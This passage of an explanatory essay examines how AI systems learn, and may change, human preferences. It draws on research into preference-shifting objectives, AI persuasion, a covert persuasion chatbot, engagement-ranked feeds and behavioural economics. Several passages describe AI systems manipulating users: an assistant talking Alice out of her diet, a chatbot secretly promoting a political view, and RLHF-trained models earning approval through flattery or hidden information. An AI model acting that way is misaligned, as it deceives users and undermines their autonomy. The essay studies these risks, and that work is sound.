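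Most people would side with the original Bob, but they can't justify that from the numbers alone. The same numbers could fit a child who hates the first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, and many people would approve of the teacher's influence. Carroll and colleagues likewise observe that a different story can make the same influence seem desirable. An observer can tell the cases apart only with a normative assumption about which changes are legitimate.

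Making the system plan less far ahead would protect Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases where the change is permanent, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change the person if this raises the long-run average reward. However, short-sighted systems have their own incentives. Clickbait satisfies a user today but makes them trust later recommendations less, so a system that considers only today will show it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

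### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could give such a system. In the table, "undisturbed" preferences are those the person would have had if the system had done nothing.

| Whose preferences count | Objective | How the system judges what happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier or undisturbed | Initial reward | By the person's preferences at the start | Keeps people from changing their minds |
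| Earlier or undisturbed | Natural shifts reward | By their undisturbed preferences | Gives no credit for helping them improve on these |
| Current or later | Real-time reward | Each moment by their preferences at that moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Current or later | Final reward | Everything by their preferences at the end | Ignores objections they had before the change |
| Current or later | Myopic reward | Only the next step, by their current preferences | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
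| Both | Constrained real-time reward | Like real-time reward, but preferences must develop as if undisturbed | May permit little except inaction |
| Both | ParetoUD | Every possible reward function must rate the result at least as high as inaction | May permit only inaction |
| One chosen set | Privileged reward | By the reward function the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |

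An AI system that relies on a person's earlier preferences can entrench them, though this approach seems safe because the system gains nothing directly by changing them. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the time a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

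Judging by a person's earlier preferences can even give a system a reason to influence them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it won't make him happy. A system that judges by his initial preferences motivates him to become one. He then hates being a poet, with a reward of −10 at every step, but the system keeps encouraging him to continue. Judging by the preferences he would have had without the system doesn't help, because he would still have wanted to be a poet.

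A system that tries to satisfy people's later preferences has a more direct reason to influence them. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. If the assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, it may find that soothing her worries about health works better than helping her keep to the diet. She would end up truly satisfied with a way of eating that would have horrified her at the start. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can then earn approval through flattery or by hiding information. Judging answers this way is closest to the final reward objective, under which converting Bob is worthwhile even if the system plans only one day ahead.

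A designer can avoid these conflicts by favoring one reward function over the others. Evans and colleagues did this in their program for the doughnut walker, which treated the walker's undiscounted rewards as the real ones.

Under ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability), the system may influence someone only if the result scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function that person could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that no other can beat under one reward function without scoring lower under another. This protects Bob, because his original self objects to the conspiracy theories. But it also forbids the piano lessons, because the two examples have the same numbers.

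Carroll and colleagues chose these invented cases to show that each objective can fail, so the cases don't show how often it would. They also assume that the system knows all the reward functions and how they change, which a real system would have to infer. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

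Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and that systems that interact with people can't avoid influencing them. They propose that a system should maximise its estimate of a person's well-being within limits on how it may change that person. One constraint limits conflict between layers of preference, such as momentary wants and long-term values. Another limits how dissatisfied the person would be with the whole course of events, judged by their final preferences.

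If Bob were thoroughly converted, he could pass both tests, because his wants and values would agree and he would be glad about what happened. Protecting him would depend on Kanwal and Tran's other requirements: that changes in what people value should be grounded in knowledge, and that the system should not manipulate people. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as manipulation and how much change to allow.

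### How well AI systems persuade people

Bob's conversion is plausible. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The models could substantially raise or lower people's belief, depending on how the models were instructed, and people who had heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterwards. Later corrections reversed the effect. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

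AI systems now persuade people better than human experts do, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation about it. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking to AI moved them about 13 points towards the position it argued for. AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and averaged eight hours of paid preparation.

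In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote replies of almost 300 words nearly instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached to compete against it. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to persuade more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

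This makes it hard to treat every change of mind as a better-informed preference. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. But people in the experiments mostly couldn't tell which claims were false, so being able to inspect the reasons gave them little protection.

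Most of AI's effect on people's opinions also faded. Among those Hackenburg and colleagues could survey again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An observer who asked these people what they wanted right after the conversation would have recorded an opinion that mostly didn't last.

### Influence in ordinary use

The people in these experiments had agreed to a persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 people used it for everyday tasks for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.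 Others used an ordinary version, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the effect was small but statistically significant. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. If support had started at 50%, the 1-point and 21-point shifts would equal 0.04σ and 0.9σ under the logit rule, compared with 2.23σ for moving Ana's cake from the back to the till.

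The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people using it never encountered the subject. But people whose conversations offered more openings heard over twice as many arguments and were no more persuaded, so lack of opportunity wasn't the whole explanation. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Participants also rated the covert version as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

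Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily, which suggests that covert persuasion would do even less on more divisive ones. But their instructions were restrained, and they didn't train the model to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of the people using the covert version had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Within three weeks the share had reached 60%, which gave the chatbot more chances to argue without any change to its arguments.

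Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power of AI in studies has not carried over to the real world. That may be true of persuasion by argument, but a recommender can also influence people by choosing what it shows them.

### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies usually rank posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning clicks, likes, shares and similar responses. This treats a click as evidence of what the user wants, much as the canteen program does with a slice of cake. Researchers can check this inference by asking users what they want to see.

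Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the posts that Twitter's engagement ranking selected for users with those they would have seen in chronological order. The engagement ranking showed more emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side. Users said they slightly preferred its selection overall but not the political posts it chose, so engagement was a fair guide to their stated preferences in general but a poor one for politics.

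Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, studied the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They labelled the values expressed in each post and found that the ranking was misaligned with users' stated values. As the title indicates, they trace this mismatch to engagement, because people respond to posts that conflict with their stated values. Predicting engagement more accurately would therefore not fix the problem and could make it worse.

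What people say they want is also an incomplete record of what they want. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the interests that 698 users of a news recommender had declared with the stories they clicked. For 77% of users, the category they clicked most was among their declared interests, compared with 62% when the researchers shuffled the declared interests between users. But of all the categories a user had declared or clicked, on average only 23% were both declared and clicked. Users may have clicked on stories they didn't care about, or cared about subjects they hadn't thought to declare, and they could click only on stories the recommender showed them.

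Turning a recommender off may not show what people would choose without its influence, because that influence may last. In a 2023 field experiment on X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, which they take as evidence that the first exposure to the ranking has lasting effects.

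If a ranked feed has changed what its long-standing users want, the choices they make after the ranking is removed don't show what they would have wanted without it. Three of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare (natural shifts, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD) depend on what would have happened if the system had done nothing. A platform could estimate this for new users by randomly giving some of them an unranked feed from their first day, but nobody has a record of the alternative for people who have used the ranked feed for years.

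## Whether people have stable preferences to find

If we ask what long-standing users of a ranked feed would have wanted without it, we assume that they would have wanted something definite. Most of the methods described so far similarly assume that Ana has a definite reward function, obscured by her circumstances, and try to recover it. Some psychologists and economists think there is often nothing to recover, because people work out what they want only when they have to choose.

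### Preferences made on the spot

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) thinks people often put their preferences together when someone asks, rather than reading them off a "master list". He illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last, who represents this view of preferences, says that "they ain't nothing till I call them".

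His evidence includes the bets that people ranked differently when pricing them and when choosing between them, but the effect isn't limited to gambling. In one study, people compared two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% took the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Some, for instance, had to supply the cost of the programme that saved more lives, which was really $55 million. A lower answer implied that they thought $55 million was too much and would choose the other programme. Only 4% of all the answers implied a choice of the programme that saved more lives.

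Slovic's explanation is that choosing makes people look for a good reason, such as saving more lives, whereas filling in a number makes them weigh lives against dollars. An observer could call either method biased, but couldn't tell from the answers which one is.

Slovic applies this view to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. Ana's choice about a slice of cake is not of this kind, so her case needs a different argument.

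### The rational person inside

Many behavioural economists respond to framing effects with *preference purification*. They treat choices that depend on the frame as mistakes, and try to work out what the person would have chosen with perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach models a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, without explaining how the inner agent forms its preferences. A planner-reward pair is easily read the same way, with the reward function as the inner agent's wishes and the planner as the shell.

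To test the picture, they imagine Joe, who chooses cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. His double, SuperReasoner, has the same feelings but also has Einstein's intelligence and Gandhi's self-control, and knows every published fact. SuperReasoner knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. But he may have no rule for weighing one against the other, in which case he can't work out which is better by reasoning. If he still feels like having whichever is more prominent, he breaks no principle of reasoning by taking it. Removing Joe's mistakes therefore may not reveal a preference that stays the same when the food is rearranged. SuperReasoner could make up a ranking if rationality required one, but there would be little reason to call it Joe's.

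Real people choosing familiar food can present the same puzzle. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers picked a snack to be delivered a week later. Whatever the delivery time, they picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Being hungry today is a poor reason to order a chocolate bar for next week, but that doesn't tell us whether the mistake is choosing the chocolate bar when hungry or choosing an apple when not.

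The critique still allows for clear mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that households make one when they overpay for identical energy, because the tariffs can be ranked by price regardless of what anyone thinks of them. The free £5 vouchers in the canteen were useful for the same reason, whereas cake and fruit can't be ranked without knowing what people think of them.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It treats rationality as structural (how preferences fit together) rather than procedural (how someone reasons). An economist could then describe a coherent set of preferences without imagining someone who reasons their way to them. But everything else SuperReasoner wants may be consistent with ranking either cake or fruit first.

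*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) proposes respecting people's choices directly, which avoids relying on hidden aims. But a criterion of this kind, such as Bernheim and Rangel's rule, can't rank Ana's lunch options.

### What practice changes

Many choices are coherent. For example, most employees in the pension study would have made the same choice under either default. An observer who says such choices reflect preferences is unlikely to be far wrong.

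Other choices may become stable with practice. Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people discover what they want through experience. Much of the evidence concerns people's tendency to ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Such gaps are smaller among experienced traders. That could be because consistent people take up trading, but List gave people trading experience in a field experiment and found that experience alone can remove an anomaly of this kind (*Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies*, 2011).

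It is less clear what people learn from the experience. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, distinguish uncertainty about the choice from uncertainty about trading, and conjecture that the second matters more. If so, people may learn more about how to trade than about what they want.

People's valuations can also move towards the prices they see. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With ten bidders, that price is above what most of them offered, so people who take it as a cue will bid more in the next round. In the matching auction for sellers, the same habit makes people ask for less. The gap between buyers' bids and sellers' asking prices then closes, even though nobody has learned anything about the mugs being traded.

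Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, cite an experiment that supports this explanation. When ten people traded mugs in repeated second-price auctions, buyers' bids rose and sellers' demands fell. When the ninth bid set the price instead, bids fell and demands rose, so practice widened the gap between buying and selling prices. Loomes and colleagues' own experiment controlled for the influence of prices, and repetition still narrowed the gap but did not reduce preference reversals.

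Slovic notes that other researchers did eliminate reversals, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can evidently learn to be consistent when inconsistency costs them money. But any consistent ranking would avoid the penalties, including one they made up for the purpose. Ana faces no such penalty in her canteen, and after many visits the position of the cake still affects her choice.

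### Reasons that a ranking leaves out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences don't fully account for human values, that rational choice theory describes people badly, and that people have no duty to follow it.

As a description, it fails partly because people's errors aren't random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people are *resource-rational*, meaning that they make good use of limited time, memory and attention, for example by relying on habits to save the effort of planning. The researchers think this assumption may succeed where a preference for short explanations failed, and it counts against the idea that people pursue the opposite of what they want. It helps less with Ana, because ignoring the back of the room saves attention and grabbing the nearest dessert saves effort, so a resource-rational Ana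 could still be a forgetful cake lover or a tempted fruit lover.

Even with a perfect model of errors, a reward function might be the wrong thing to look for. Suppose Ana promises on Monday to give up cake until Friday. The value of eating a slice on Wednesday then depends on her promise, and a reward for each action in each state can't represent this unless the programmer includes the promise in the state.

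Assigning each option a single number also implies that people can compare any two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. That person may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two experiments in which about half of the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

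Finally, a ranking omits the reasons behind it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps. The person judges the options by each of their values, weighs those values against one another as far as they can, and then acts. If Ana turns down cake because of the sugar, an observer who knows her reason can predict that she will take a sugar-free slice of cake, but an observer who knows only that she ranks fruit above cake can't.

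The usual argument that people *should* have a complete ranking is that others could exploit them without one. Suppose Ana prefers a large slice of cake to a small one but can't compare either with fruit. A trader offers her fruit for her large slice, then a small slice for the fruit. She has no objection to either swap, yet she ends up with less cake than she had. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that she only needs to refuse anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She turned down the large slice when she traded it for fruit, so she would refuse the small one, and she doesn't need to rank cake against fruit to do so.

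They add that finding the best option is computationally infeasible for many utility functions, so even a very intelligent agent may do better with approximations. Consistency also does not make a person's aims acceptable, since someone who wanted only to hurt people could be perfectly consistent.

### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with norms suited to its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant. They say a good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, lets people's values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. They think the people a system affects should negotiate its norms.

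They argue that training from human feedback already works roughly this way. Developers typically ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it. The ratings are therefore evidence about a standard, even though developers call them preferences.

However, developers must also infer norms from what people do and say. If raters give high marks to flattering answers, flattery may be part of what they mean by good assistance, or they may be applying a stricter standard badly. The ratings alone can't show which, for the same reason that Ana's visits can't show whether she wants cake. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies here, with the norm in place of the reward function and the raters' way of applying it in place of the planner.

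An advantage of norms is that people can write them down, argue over the wording and vote on them. A rule adopted this way has authority because people adopted it, whether or not it matches preferences they already had. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also accept norms that people *would* have agreed to, which loses some of this advantage because somebody has to work out what that agreement would have been. Li warns that real negotiation depends on institutions that some communities lack, so it could worsen existing inequalities.

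A norm may also leave open the original question of what a person wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences. Under the standard of a good assistant, it should respect Ana's wishes about lunch, but it still has to find out what they are.

### Working out one value from another

An observer might learn more of those wishes from what Ana is already known to value. De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that we do this constantly. We can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even though we have never seen them near one, because a scorpion threatens the health and safety that nearly everyone values.

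In his proposal, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is what o is worth in itself, and Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes, by the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of another outcome x. The sum runs over all the outcomes that o affects.

His example is a woman called Miriam who is considering a flu jab. Suppose flu is worth −10 to her and staying well is worth 0. She thinks the jab would cut her risk of flu from 20% to 5% but give her a sore arm, which is worth −0.5. The lower risk is worth (0.05 × −10) − (0.20 × −10) = 1.5 to her, so the jab is worth 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. An observer who knows how she feels about flu and sore arms, and what she believes about the jab, can predict that she will want it before she has had the chance to get one. Conversely, if she gets the jab, that suggests she wants to avoid flu, whereas a standard program might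 conclude that she finds injections rewarding.

This could help predict what Ana will do when the cake is on the trolley, since an observer who knows how she feels about walking, sugar and chocolate may make a good guess.

But the method must first infer some values from behaviour, and for this de Font-Reaulx assumes that people pursue their aims sensibly given their beliefs. The impossibility proof therefore still applies. If we reverse the sign of everything Miriam values in itself, the formula reverses the sign of everything else, and an opposite planner again produces the same behaviour.

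The observer also can't get r(o) from the formula. An observer who knows that Ana cares about her health knows one reason for her to avoid cake, but not how much the taste matters to her. De Font-Reaulx defines a value as how someone would judge an outcome on encountering it, so if Ana judges the same slice differently by the till and at the back of the room, the slice has two values under this definition.

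### What to serve when there is no answer

Suppose Ana doesn't form a preference between cake and fruit until she sees the counter. Then the question of which she truly prefers has no answer, and we can't calculate how much she loses when an assistant brings her one or the other.

This differs from liking both equally. If the simplified Ana were indifferent, a 10p discount on the fruit should make her take fruit every time. If she still takes cake when it's by the till, and still takes fruit when the cake is at the back and discounted, indifference is a poor explanation. The test can't prove that she has no preference, because someone who wants fruit but grabs any cake within reach might also ignore a 10p discount.

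The assistant has to bring something, so its designer must decide what should count. Infante and colleagues compare such decisions to fitting untidy data into a model. A researcher mapping unemployment may have to give one address to a person with two homes, but wouldn't claim to have discovered where they truly live. Infante and colleagues call this *regularisation* and don't object to it as long as nobody presents the result as the person's hidden preference.

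Designers have at least four options, and the impossibility proof affects each differently. The proof is about splitting Ana's policy into wants and mistakes. A designer who aims for something she says or does, such as her answer to a particular question, doesn't need that split and has only the ordinary difficulty of predicting what she will say or do. The proof applies again if the designer treats her answer as a sign of her underlying wants.

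| What the assistant goes by | What it still has to infer | When the impossibility proof applies |
|---|---|---|
| Her considered judgement | What she would decide after reflection, and what sort of reflection counts | If the judgement is supposed to reveal a preference she already had |
| Her later approval | Whether she will be glad of the lunch afterwards | If approval is supposed to prove that the lunch was what she wanted |
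| Her instructions | What her words mean and which cases they cover | If the assistant looks behind the words for her real wishes |
| An agreed rule | Who agreed to it and how it applies today | If the assistant works out from people's supposed wants what they would have agreed to |

Considered judgement may depend on how a person considers. Infante and colleagues recall how the statistician Leonard Savage first responded to two hypothetical choices:

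- $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million with an 89% chance of $500,000;
- an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million.

Savage preferred the certain $500,000 in the first pair of gambles and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. These preferences were inconsistent under his own theory. If u is the value of a prize and winning nothing counts as 0, the first preference implies 0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2.5 million), and the second implies the reverse. He then redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, decided that he cared more about the safer prize, and changed his mind about the second pair. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the inconsistency. Someone else might have kept the second preference and given up the certain $500,000.

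Ana's later approval may not show which lunch to choose. If she forms her view from what is in front of her, she may be glad of whichever she gets, cake or fruit. Using later approval as the test also gives the assistant a reason to influence what she approves of.

Specific instructions avoid both problems. "Bring me fruit on weekdays" leaves the assistant little to infer. But Ana has to decide on that instruction in some setting, and an order form that lists cake first also frames her choice. One advantage of an agreed rule, such as fruit unless the customer orders something else, is that everyone can know it beforehand. The rule will suit some customers better than others, and the people who write it are responsible for that.

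For lunch, a sensible designer would ask Ana in plain terms, follow her answer and let her change it easily. More serious choices need more care. Slovic discusses patients who must choose a treatment but have no settled view of it. A doctor who explains the options to such a patient helps form the patient's preference, and the philosopher Douglas MacLean argued that doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient.
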